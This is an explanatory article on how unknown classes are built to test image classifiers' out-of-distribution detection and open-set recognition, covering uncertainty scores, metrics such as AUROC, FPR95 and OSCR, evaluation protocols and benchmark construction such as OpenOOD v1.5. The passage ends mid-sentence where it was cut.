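# How unknown classes are constructed to train, calibrate and test model uncertainty

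## What an unknown class is and how its detection is scored

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that researchers often use to test classifiers, the list has ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. If a classifier trained on these classes receives a photograph of an apple, its last step still converts its ten outputs into probabilities that sum to one. None of the outputs stands for "something else", so all of the probability goes to wrong answers. At best, the classifier spreads the probability across the classes so that the highest value is low, which the operator can treat as a reason to set the picture aside.

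Classifiers often do worse than that. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a CIFAR-10 classifier gave its top class an average probability of 72% on photographs of scenes. A handwritten-digit classifier gave its top digit a probability of 91% on random noise.

Checking whether a model becomes less certain on such inputs is now a standard test of its uncertainty. *probly* (2026) describes it as a common proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, the part of uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. The test needs samples of unknown classes, but any collection a developer can assemble covers only a tiny part of them. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that the known classes are finite and the possible classes are infinite, so the unknown classes are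 infinite too. A bigger collection would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how often each unknown class will appear in deployment, and a developer who had the full list could train the classifier on it. Every test therefore uses stand-ins, such as classes withheld from training, pictures from another dataset, or generated images.

A known class is one that developers train the model to recognise, and its samples are also called in-distribution. An auxiliary unknown is a sample from outside the known classes that developers have before the test. A test unknown also comes from outside the known classes, but evaluators use it only to score the method. For example, if apples are not a known class, a picture of an apple is an auxiliary unknown when developers tune the method on apples, and a test unknown when apples first appear in the test.

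Papers use different terms for unknown classes. Dhamija and colleagues call auxiliary unknowns "known unknown", "background" or "garbage", and test unknowns "unknown unknown". *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) calls auxiliary unknowns "negative". *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) keeps the older term "known unknown". One set of its experiments takes four known classes from CIFAR-10 and a number of unknown classes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It then takes the same number of "known unknown" classes for training from the remaining CIFAR-100 classes.

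Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) in earlier work, so they proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detection. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if one can choose a region of picture-label pairs that contains as much of its probability as one likes and practically none of the known distribution's. A new class therefore qualifies however closely its pictures resemble the known ones, because its label never occurs among the known pairs. Detecting it can be hard because the detector sees only the picture. A blurred picture of a dog remains a known sample for a classifier that has a dog class.

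### Open-set recognition and OOD detection

Two research communities work on detecting unknown classes. In open-set recognition, a system must classify known samples correctly and reject unknown ones. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) gives the example of a system that is trained on handwritten zeros and ones, then tested on twos and threes as well. It must tell zeros from ones and reject the twos and threes. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the system only has to separate known samples from unknown ones. A system that labeled every zero a one and every one a zero could still score perfectly at OOD detection, but it would be useless for open-set recognition.

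The communities also get their unknowns from different places. According to *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), OOD researchers usually train one model and test it against several other datasets, whereas open-set researchers withhold some categories and train a new model for each split. Wang and colleagues trace the term "open-set recognition" to a 2012 paper, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection".

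Wang and colleagues ran methods from open-set recognition and OOD detection on each other's benchmarks and found that methods that did well at one task tended to do well at the other, so evidence from one field is usually relevant to the other. But Bisgin and colleagues object that many tests published as open-set recognition use known and unknown classes that look nothing alike, which makes them tests of OOD detection.

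### Scores that rank inputs by familiarity

Both tasks need an uncertainty score, a number computed for each input that ranks inputs from familiar to unfamiliar. Five scores recur throughout the literature. In the formulas below the classifier has $K$ known classes and produces for an input $x$ the raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which practitioners call logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

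$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The vector $\phi(x)$ holds the network's features, the internal description of the input from which the last layer computes the logits.

| Score | Formula | Value for a familiar input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $\max_c p_c$ | high |
| Maximum logit | $\max_c z_c$ | high |
| Energy | $-\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$ | low |
| Predictive entropy | $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ | low |
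| Mahalanobis distance | $\min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$ | low |

Maximum softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, is the top probability in the apple example. Predictive entropy uses all the probabilities. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally probable. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, which equals $\log K$ minus the entropy and so ranks inputs in the reverse order. The divergence's results correlated highly with those of the top probability.

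Softmax probabilities, however, depend only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. In a three-class classifier, an input with logits 10, 8 and 8 and another with logits 2, 0 and 0 both get a top probability of 79% and the same entropy. Their maximum logits are 10 and 2, and their energies are about −10.2 and −2.2. The information lost by softmax can matter because, as Dhamija and colleagues observed, unknown inputs often produce feature vectors of smaller magnitude than known ones do. Wang and colleagues accordingly call maximum logit and energy "magnitude aware".

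The Mahalanobis distance uses features rather than logits. The developer averages the features of the training samples in each known class $c$ to get a centre $\mu_c$. One covariance matrix $\Sigma$, estimated for all classes together, describes how features scatter around their centres. The score is the squared distance from the new input's features to the nearest centre, with less weight given to directions in which known samples vary more. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) uses a version that first scales every feature vector to length one.

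The sign of a score depends on the convention used. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) defines every score so that larger means more unknown, so it negates the maximum softmax probability. *Beyond the Simplex* (2026) also stores its scores this way but flips their sign for one of its measures. In what follows, a high score means familiar, so energy, entropy and Mahalanobis distance take a minus sign.

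### AUROC, FPR95 and OSCR

An operator turns a score into a decision by picking a threshold and accepting as known every input that scores at or above it. A lower threshold accepts more samples, both known and unknown. The most common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random known sample scores higher than a random unknown one.

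Suppose a detector gives four known samples the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unknown samples the scores 0.7 and 0.3. There are eight pairs of one known and one unknown sample. The known samples at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both unknowns, which puts four pairs in the right order. Those at 0.6 and 0.4 score higher than only the unknown at 0.3, which adds two more. Six of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 75%. Chance gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel rate 70% to 80% as "fair" on a rough scale that they call debatable.

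AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the samples, so a detector can do well with scores that make no sense as confidences. The digit classifier that was 91% confident on random noise still reached an AUROC of 90% against that noise, because real digits tended to score even higher. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common unknowns are, unlike the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which many papers report alongside it. In the test with scenes, a random detector would have had an AUPR of 33% with the known samples as the positive class and 67% with the unknown ones.

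FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is measured at a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of the known samples. It is the share of unknowns that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. With only four known samples, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold falls to 0.4. The detector then accepts the unknown at 0.7 and rejects the one at 0.3, which gives an FPR95 of 50%.

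The definition just given treats known samples as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues instead treat unknowns as positive, which makes FPR95 the share of known samples that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unknowns. This choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it can change FPR95. Both definitions give 50% in the example, but if the known sample at 0.6 had scored 0.75, the first would still give 50% and the second would give 25%. An operator can set the threshold that accepts 95% of known samples using only known samples, but needs unknowns to set the threshold that catches 95% of unknowns.

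Similar abbreviations can also refer to different quantities. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), a study of brain recordings, reports "F@C95", the false positive rate at 95% of closed-set accuracy. Closed-set accuracy is accuracy on the known classes with no rejection. The threshold therefore depends on how many samples the model classifies correctly, so a weak classifier changes what F@C95 refers to.

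AUROC and FPR95 both ignore whether the model gives an accepted known sample the right label. Dhamija and colleagues introduced the open-set classification rate, or OSCR, to take that into account. It is a curve with two quantities, which Bisgin and colleagues write out for a threshold $\theta$ as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

$$\mathrm{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known samples with the correct class on top and a score} \ge \theta}{\text{all known samples}}$$

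$$\mathrm{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown samples with a top score} \ge \theta}{\text{all unknown samples}}$$

CCR stands for correct classification rate. If the model mislabels the known sample at 0.8 in the six-score example, AUROC stays at 75%. At the lowest threshold the model accepts everything, so FPR is 100% and CCR is 75%, which is the closed-set accuracy. A threshold of 0.5 accepts three known samples, two of them with correct labels, and one unknown, so FPR and CCR are both 50%. Rejecting both unknowns requires a threshold above 0.7. Only the known sample at 0.9 is then both accepted and correctly labeled, so CCR falls to 25%.

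Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" the use of AUROC for open-set classification, and one of their results shows why. The known classes were dogs, and the unknowns were devices, vehicles and food. They trained a network with an extra output for auxiliary unknowns and scored it several ways. The maximum logit gave an AUROC of 97%, and OpenMax, a method that models how far training samples lie from the centre of their class, gave 91%. But at a threshold that accepts one unknown in a thousand, the maximum logit correctly classified 2% of the dogs and OpenMax 31%. The two had nearly the same closed-set accuracy, so errors in telling the dog classes apart do not explain the reversal. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody who cares about false positives would choose.

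Many authors reduce OSCR to a single number, the area under the curve, which makes comparisons uncertain. Bisgin and colleagues point out that some models give so many unknowns the highest possible score that no threshold reaches a low false positive rate. Their curves therefore don't extend to low rates, and areas computed over different ranges aren't comparable. Practice remains mixed in 2026. *Beyond the Simplex* converts the curve to a non-decreasing step function before computing the area, while *SmoothOperator* (2026) reports a summary of the curve together with the CCR at a false positive rate of 5%.

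### Blind and calibrated protocols

These measures are calculated the same way whatever the developer did before the test, so a figure such as an AUROC of 90% should be reported with the data used to develop the method. In a blind protocol, developers may not use any unknown samples before the test. In a calibrated protocol, they may use auxiliary unknowns to train the model, tune its settings or set the threshold. The calibrated protocol has a same-source form, in which the auxiliary and test unknowns come from the same classes or the same dataset, and a held-out-source form, in which they come from different ones.

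| Protocol | Training | Tuning | Threshold setting | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Knowns | Knowns | Knowns | Knowns and test unknowns |
| Calibrated, same-source | Knowns, optionally auxiliary unknowns | Knowns, optionally auxiliary unknowns | Knowns, optionally auxiliary unknowns | Knowns and new samples from the auxiliary classes or dataset |
| Calibrated, held-out-source | Knowns, optionally auxiliary unknowns | Knowns, optionally auxiliary unknowns | Knowns, optionally auxiliary unknowns | Knowns and unknowns from other classes or datasets |

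A protocol is blind unless at least one of the optional entries applies. Outlier exposure has an entry in the training column because it trains a classifier to give low-confidence outputs on auxiliary unknowns. Other methods use auxiliary unknowns only for tuning and don't change the network, so a score's formula doesn't determine which protocol applies. For example, *DUO* (2026) presents two versions of one detector. The main version selects its settings using only known samples. The DUO-OODVal variant differs only in using part of one auxiliary dataset to choose which internal features and noise levels the detector relies on.

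Lee and Kang state the two calibrated forms most clearly, calling them "within" and "hold-out". They split every unknown dataset in half. In the within protocol, the detector learns from one half of a dataset and is tested on the other. In the hold-out protocol, it learns from halves of all the other datasets and is tested on the same half as before. Both protocols use the same known samples, so any difference in AUROC comes from whether the detector has learned from that particular dataset. Testing only on new images from the same dataset would not reveal this effect, because a detector that has learned to recognise a dataset will also recognise its unused half.

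In both forms, the developer has no access to the test samples. Zhang and colleagues list four earlier papers that instead set their parameters on the test samples. In Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, the unknowns for training and tuning share no class with the test unknowns, but both can come from the same dataset. For CIFAR-10, the tuning images come from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and the test includes other classes from Tiny ImageNet. Under the definitions above, that part of the test is same-source, while the part that uses house numbers or textures is held-out-source.

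Other papers use different names for the same arrangements. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which tries to identify the language model behind a coding assistant, registers 16 models as known, tunes its detector with four "development unknowns" and reserves four different "test unknowns" for the final test. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) uses disjoint "validation unknown" and "test unknown" categories. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026) calls its auxiliary samples "pseudo-unknown" and the stage that uses them to pick a threshold "calibration".

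Calibration has an older meaning in the study of uncertainty. Probability calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. A calibrated protocol does not require this agreement, and neither does good detection of unknowns. Squaring the six scores in the example would remove any agreement between score and accuracy, but it would not change their order, so the AUROC would stay the same. Conversely, a model that gives each of ten equally common classes 10% on every input has perfect probability calibration on the known classes, but an AUROC of 50%. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also warns that a method may be well calibrated yet uninformative.

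Measurements on real networks also show that one method can detect unknown classes better than another and still be worse calibrated. In *VOLTA* (2026), with CIFAR-10 as the known set and CIFAR-100 as the unknown one, a method that averages the predictions of many randomly thinned copies of a network reached an AUROC of 84%, higher than that of the paper's own method. But its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was more than four percentage points, considerably worse than that of the paper's method.

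## How test sets of unknown classes are built

Evaluators get test unknowns in five main ways. They withhold classes of one dataset, take samples from a second dataset, divide a large dataset by similarity, keep only pictures that fool an existing model, or generate pictures. The unknown samples should differ from the known ones in what they show, but they often also differ in camera, cropping or style. A detector can react to any of these differences, so the meaning of a high AUROC depends on how the evaluators built the set.

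### Withholding classes from one dataset

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) use the most common method for building an open-set test. They pick six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes at random, train a network on those six and test it on pictures from all ten. They repeat the experiment five times and average the results.

When known and unknown classes are drawn at random from the same collection, their pictures share a resolution and photographic style, so a detector can't do well just by noticing that a picture comes from somewhere else. But a random draw leaves the similarity between known and unknown classes to chance. A network trained on cats will probably reject withheld dogs less reliably than withheld ships. Five runs cover at most five of the 210 ways to choose six classes out of ten.

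The method also makes the classification problem smaller. Zhang and colleagues consider it well suited to studying near unknowns, which closely resemble the known classes, but object that a test with six known and four unknown classes is less representative of the real world.

In *PEOS-Net*, Jansi and Kavitha (2026) applied the method to photographs of tomato leaves, with eight known classes and two diseases as unknowns. Their detector reached an average AUROC of 87%. They note that all the pictures come from one source, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work on other crops, in poor lighting or on pictures without a leaf. They used 500 pictures of each unknown disease to choose the detector's settings and threshold, and another 500 of each to test it, which makes this a same-source calibrated protocol, as defined above. The 87% therefore applies to new pictures of two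 diseases already used for tuning, and the figure could be different for a third disease.

### Openness

Papers that withhold classes often report how "open" their test is. The measure comes from Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, who define it from three counts:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times N_{\text{training}}}{N_{\text{testing}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

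$N_{\text{training}}$ is the number of classes used in training, $N_{\text{testing}}$ is the number in the test, and $N_{\text{target}}$ is the number the system has to identify. In the CIFAR-10 recipe, the network trains on six classes and has to identify the same six, but the test contains all ten. Openness is therefore $1 - \sqrt{12/16}$, or about 13%. If the network trained on all ten classes and the test contained no others, the fraction would be 20/20 and openness would be zero.

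Scheirer and colleagues added the square root so that openness grows gradually. Without it, the same test would have an openness of 25%, and openness would approach 100% with only a moderate number of classes. *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022) uses 15 known classes from CIFAR-100 and raises the number of unknown classes from 15 to 85, which raises openness from 18% to 49%. The accuracy of a network with a plain linear output layer drops rapidly over that range. But accuracy also depends on the share of test pictures that come from unknown classes, which rises with the number of unknown classes unless evaluators hold it fixed.

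The openness formula has no term for similarity, so two tests with equal openness can differ greatly in difficulty. If an evaluator replaced the four withheld CIFAR-10 classes with four handwritten digits, the test would become much easier for most detectors, but openness would still be 13%. Scheirer and colleagues wanted to describe how much of the world a recognition problem leaves out, and they did this by counting classes. They excluded the number of training pictures per class because it affects a classifier's accuracy but isn't a property of the problem. Adding similarity would require choosing a way to measure it, and different choices give different answers, as the ImageNet splits described below show.

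### Borrowing a second dataset

In OOD detection, evaluators usually take the unknown classes from a second dataset. When the known classes come from CIFAR-10, a popular choice is SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The evaluator checks that the two datasets have no classes in common, removes any stray pictures of known classes from the second, resizes all the images to the same size and compares the model's scores on the two datasets. For their CIFAR-10 test, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 pictures of known classes from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, a collection of scenes.

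Taking unknown classes from other datasets lets the classifier keep all ten of its classes, and the evaluator can test one trained network against any number of these datasets. But the evaluator can't control how the pictures were taken and processed. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, observe that a detector can identify some borrowed sets from local image statistics alone, without recognizing what the pictures show. Zhang and colleagues left two once-popular sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, out of their benchmark because the images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial.

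Borrowed sets can also stop separating good detectors from mediocre ones. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, tested detectors trained on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a set of house-number pictures, and six scored above 99%. But two generative models, which rate a picture by how probable they find it, had AUROCs of 7% and 8% because they almost always rated the house numbers as more probable than the CIFAR-10 pictures. A far unknown, one that a person can easily see doesn't resemble the known classes, can therefore still expose a serious fault in a detector.

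An evaluator can make known and unknown images differ less in source by taking the unknown classes from a related dataset. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of a larger collection called Tiny Images, so their images look much alike. Testing a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 provides much of the same control over image source as withholding some CIFAR-10 classes from training, while letting the classifier train on all ten.

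### Splitting a large dataset by similarity

ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, so an evaluator can withhold hundreds of classes and still train on hundreds more. Having so many classes also lets the evaluator choose the unknown ones by their similarity to the known ones instead of at random.

For a benchmark called UIMNET, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, split ImageNet's classes into known and unknown by appearance. They ran the images through a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image network, and averaged its features over each class to get 1,000 vectors. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the two closest clusters until only two large ones remained. These merges form a tree with one class at each of its 1,000 tips. They took 266 classes from the left of the tree's root as known and the first 266 from the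 right as unknown, and left out the other 468.

They argue that this makes the test more realistic than one with a borrowed dataset, because both groups come from ImageNet and should have similar image statistics. But taking the groups from opposite sides of the root also tends to keep similar classes together. If two dog breeds have similar features, the algorithm merges them early and they end up on the same side. The split therefore controls for source, as withholding does, but probably contains fewer close pairs of known and unknown classes than a random split would. It also depends on the features of one network, and a different network might produce a different tree.

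Other evaluators divide ImageNet by meaning. Its classes come from WordNet, a database that files each noun under more general ones, so an evaluator can make dogs the known classes and pick unknowns from nearby branches, such as other animals, or distant ones, such as vehicles. *Large Scale Open Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, 2023) proposed new protocols partly because an earlier one had separated the unknowns only by visual similarity. Classes that are close in meaning don't always look alike. In WordNet, for example, a whale is closer to a dog than to a shark, but it looks more like a shark.

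### Keeping the images that fool a model

Most unknown pictures in a large collection are easy to reject, and they can hide a detector's failures on the few that are hard. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-O entirely from hard ones. They started with ImageNet-22K, a larger collection that includes the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, and removed those classes. From the remaining pictures, they kept those that a ResNet-50 classifier assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence. Graduate students then selected 2,000 clear pictures by hand. For the known classes, the test uses 200 ImageNet classes chosen so that mistaking one for another would be an egregious error.

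One of the resulting unknowns is *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which looks similar to a known class, triceratops. Hendrycks and colleagues took ImageNet-O's unknowns from ImageNet-22K because its makers had collected it in the same way as the 1,000-class version. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz therefore look mistaken when they criticise ImageNet-O for taking its unknowns from varied sources outside ImageNet, whose statistics a classifier could easily pick up.

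More seriously, filtering favours detectors that weren't used to do it. Suppose two detectors each wrongly accept 10% of a large pool of pictures of unknown classes, and their errors are independent. If an evaluator keeps only the pictures that the first detector accepts, it will fail on 100% of the new test and the second on 10%, although they are equally good.

Different networks' errors are not independent, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that the ImageNet-O pictures also fooled networks that were not used to select them. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, performed at about chance level when telling ImageNet-O from the known classes. This is good evidence that the pictures are hard for image networks in general. But they used the top softmax probability both to select the pictures and to measure how hard they were for other networks. A detector that uses another score, such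 as the Mahalanobis distance, might look better on ImageNet-O simply because the pictures were not selected to be hard for it.

### Noise, corrupted and generated images

Random noise images are the easiest unknowns to make. An evaluator can generate as many as needed, and none will contain a known object by accident. But a camera in normal use never produces such images, so a detector that rejects them all may still accept a photo of an apple when apples are not a known class.

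Corrupted photographs look more realistic, but researchers differ on whether to label them known or unknown. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz describe earlier work that blurred pictures of known classes or added noise to them, and treated the results as unknown. Zhang and colleagues sample 10,000 pictures from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, and count them all as known, in line with their definition of OOD. Flagging a blurred picture of a known class as unknown would therefore be correct in the first kind of test and an error in the second. The first kind measures sensitivity to covariate shift, a change in how a picture looks while its class stays the same. The other constructions are meant to test sensitivity to semantic shift, a change in what the picture shows.

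Generative models can produce pictures that are new and fairly realistic. Some developers use them to make auxiliary unknowns for training, but Yoon and colleagues use them for testing, in a method called Evaluation-via-Generation. They do this because a set of house-number pictures contains only some of the possible colours, angles and shapes, and a detector might fail on the ones in between.

The method needs a generator $g$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture. Yoon and colleagues tried three. One rotates, shifts, scales and shears an existing picture. Another changes its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The third is StyleGAN2, a network that they trained on the unknown dataset to produce new pictures like those in it. They then search for the $z$ whose picture looks most familiar to the detector. Ordinary optimisation can get stuck at a picture that only beats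 its immediate neighbours, so they instead draw random samples from a distribution that favours familiar-looking pictures. If $s$ is the detector's score, with high values for familiar inputs, the distribution is

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{\,s(g(z))/T}$$

where $Z$ makes the total probability equal one and the temperature $T$ sets how strongly the distribution favours high scores. The search makes a small random change to $z$. If the new picture scores higher, the search moves there. If it scores lower, the search still moves there some of the time, which allows it to escape from dead ends. After 2,000 such steps it keeps the highest-scoring picture it has passed. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 of these searches against each detector and calculated the AUROC on the pictures they found.

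The known set was CIFAR-10. These are the results for three detectors that had looked almost the same on the original house numbers:

| Detector | Original SVHN | Rotated, shifted, scaled or sheared | Recoloured | Generated by StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.3% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |

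CSI detects unknowns using features that a network learned without labels. Yoon and colleagues suggest that CSI withstood the first two generators because its training used similar transformations. The Mahalanobis detector did far worse than chance on the StyleGAN2 pictures, even though some of its settings are tuned on a separate part of the unknown dataset. SNGP, a method meant to make a network less certain on inputs far from its training data, had an AUROC of 99.4% on the original pictures. Yet the search found a generated picture that SNGP scored as more familiar than all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures.

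These figures come from the worst pictures a search could find, so they don't measure how often a detector will fail in use. Each detector is also tested on its own set of pictures, so the AUROCs in a column don't come from a shared test. Outlier exposure and CSI could each detect the pictures that the other had missed. The method does show that an AUROC of 99% on a borrowed dataset can depend on the particular pictures in it.

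### The layout of OpenOOD v1.5

Since every construction has gaps, benchmark designers combine several. OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, assigns each known dataset a group of near unknowns, a group of far unknowns, and separate unknowns for training and tuning:

| Known set | Near test sets | Far test sets | Auxiliary training set | Validation unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 | 1,000 pictures from 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes |
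| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 | The same 1,000 pictures |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ImageNet-800 | 1,763 other OpenImage-O pictures |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | None | The same 1,763 pictures |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, and iNaturalist contains plants and animals. SSB-hard, part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, has 49,000 pictures in 980 classes from a larger version of ImageNet. NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected pictures. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, the usual version of ImageNet, and its auxiliary training set contains the other 800.

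To build TIN-597, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and used WordNet to remove 203 that were related to CIFAR classes. In the first version of OpenOOD, some training unknowns shared classes with the test unknowns, which turned the test into ordinary classification. Zhang and colleagues offer no auxiliary training set for ImageNet-1K because they had trouble finding pictures that don't overlap with the test.

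"Near" and "far" mean different things in different rows. For the CIFAR sets, Zhang and colleagues sorted the unknowns by content, counting objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. They expected the far group to be easier to detect, but for CIFAR-100 the top softmax probability had an AUROC of 80% on near unknowns and 78% on far ones.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that sorting datasets into near and far by content was ambiguous, so a dataset was labelled near if existing detectors did badly on it. A lower average on the near group therefore partly reflects how the group was chosen, and later detectors may not show the same gap. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a new method on the same five datasets. With one network, the method has a false positive rate of 42% on NINCO, a near dataset, and 43% on Textures, a far one.

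OpenOOD also has "full-spectrum" versions of both ImageNet tests. These keep the same unknowns but add altered images of known classes to the known examples, including the corrupted ones from ImageNet-C. A detector then has to reject new classes without rejecting altered images of known ones.

OpenOOD v1.5 still appeared to be the latest release in June 2026, according to GitPedia's *OpenOOD* page (2026), an automatically generated copy of the project's code page. The developers say they would like to build a v2.0 for language and multimodal models. Others have extended the benchmark or proposed replacements. *OpenHAIV* (2025) mentions an OpenOOD-VLM for models that combine vision and language. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* introduces a harder set, ImageNet-X, on the grounds that scores on conventional benchmarks have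 reached their ceiling.

### Three tests for one ten-class classifier

Suppose a developer has a classifier for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and wants to know how it handles unknown ones. To use dogs, frogs, horses and automobiles as the unknown classes, the developer has to train a new network on the other six with the same method, because the existing classifier has already learned all ten. The test shows whether this training method produces a network that detects new kinds of object in familiar-looking pictures. The developer has to assume that the result also holds for the ten-class network.

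The developer can test the existing classifier directly on house numbers from SVHN to see whether it sets aside pictures of a plainly different type. A high AUROC would be useful to an operator who expects such pictures, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier reacted to the digits or to the way the photographs were cropped.

For a filtered test, the developer could train a second network on CIFAR-10 and run it on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-100. After checking for overlapping classes, the developer keeps the pictures to which the second network gives a top probability of at least 95%. Say 300 remain, and the original classifier accepts 240 of them at its usual threshold. This 80% rate suggests that the classifier makes many of the same mistakes as the second network. But those 240 pictures are only 2.4% of the original 10,000. To find out how often the classifier accepts CIFAR-100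 pictures in general, the developer would also have to run it on the 9,700 that the filter removed.

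## The case for keeping unknown classes out until the test

Some researchers hold that developers should use no unknown samples before the test. A classifier in use will meet classes that nobody anticipated, so a detector tuned on samples labelled unknown has had help that it won't have in deployment. If developers tune a detector using apples as the unknown class and it then rejects pears, its success may be partly due to the tuning on apples. On this view, only a blind protocol measures how well a method handles classes its developers didn't foresee.

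### From open space to tuning sets

The argument began in open-set recognition. Scheirer and colleagues consider a system that has to recognise dogs. Quoting Zhou and Huang's line that "each negative example is negative in its own way", they argue that developers can collect a fair sample of dogs but not of everything else. Suppose the developers train a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups of samples, to separate dogs from frogs and birds. It will label everything on the dogs' side of the boundary a dog, including a raccoon and inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. Adding more kinds of animal to the training data corrects the boundary only for those kinds.

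They call the region far from all known samples open space. If $f(x)$ is 1 where the system labels an input a dog and 0 elsewhere, one way to define the risk is

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

where $O$ is open space and $S_O$ is a large ball containing both open space and the training dogs. The ratio is the share of the "dog" region that lies in open space. Developers can reduce it by drawing a tighter boundary around the dogs, which requires no raccoons. This version of open-set recognition isn't entirely blind, though. It allows training on frogs and birds as negatives, and keeps a further group of unknown classes for the test.

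OOD researchers later applied a stricter form of the argument to detectors with adjustable settings. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) criticises ODIN, a detector that slightly alters each picture before scoring it, because its developers tuned the size of the alteration on unknown samples. The paper argues that the space of possible unknowns is too large to cover, so the choice of samples can bias the result. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Macêdo, Ren and colleagues, 2019) adds that such tuning commonly makes performance estimates too optimistic. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several leading detectors on different unknown datasets and found that their ranking could change with the dataset.

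Hsu and colleagues also found a way to choose the size of ODIN's alteration without using unknown pictures. The alteration tends to raise the scores of known pictures more than those of unknown ones, so they try six sizes and keep the one that gives known validation pictures the highest total score. Together with a redesigned last layer, this came close to methods tuned on unknowns and sometimes beat them. But Macêdo and colleagues point out that Hsu and colleagues used the same CIFAR validation pictures to choose the settings and to build the tests, which may have inflated the results. Developers who tune without unknowns still need separate known samples for tuning and testing.

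### Setting a threshold with known samples

A developer can set a threshold without using unknown classes by scoring validation pictures of known classes, which the classifier did not train on, and picking a quantile of the scores. With 1,000 pictures, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 51st. If there are no ties, 50 pictures score below the threshold and the detector accepts the other 950, or 95%. Training pictures would work poorly because networks are usually more confident on them. The threshold would be too high, and the detector would reject too many new pictures of known classes.

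A quantile from a finite sample is only an estimate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a small correction that gives an exact guarantee. The developer sets aside $n$ known samples $X_1, \dots, X_n$ for calibration and, for a new input $x$ with score $s(x)$, computes

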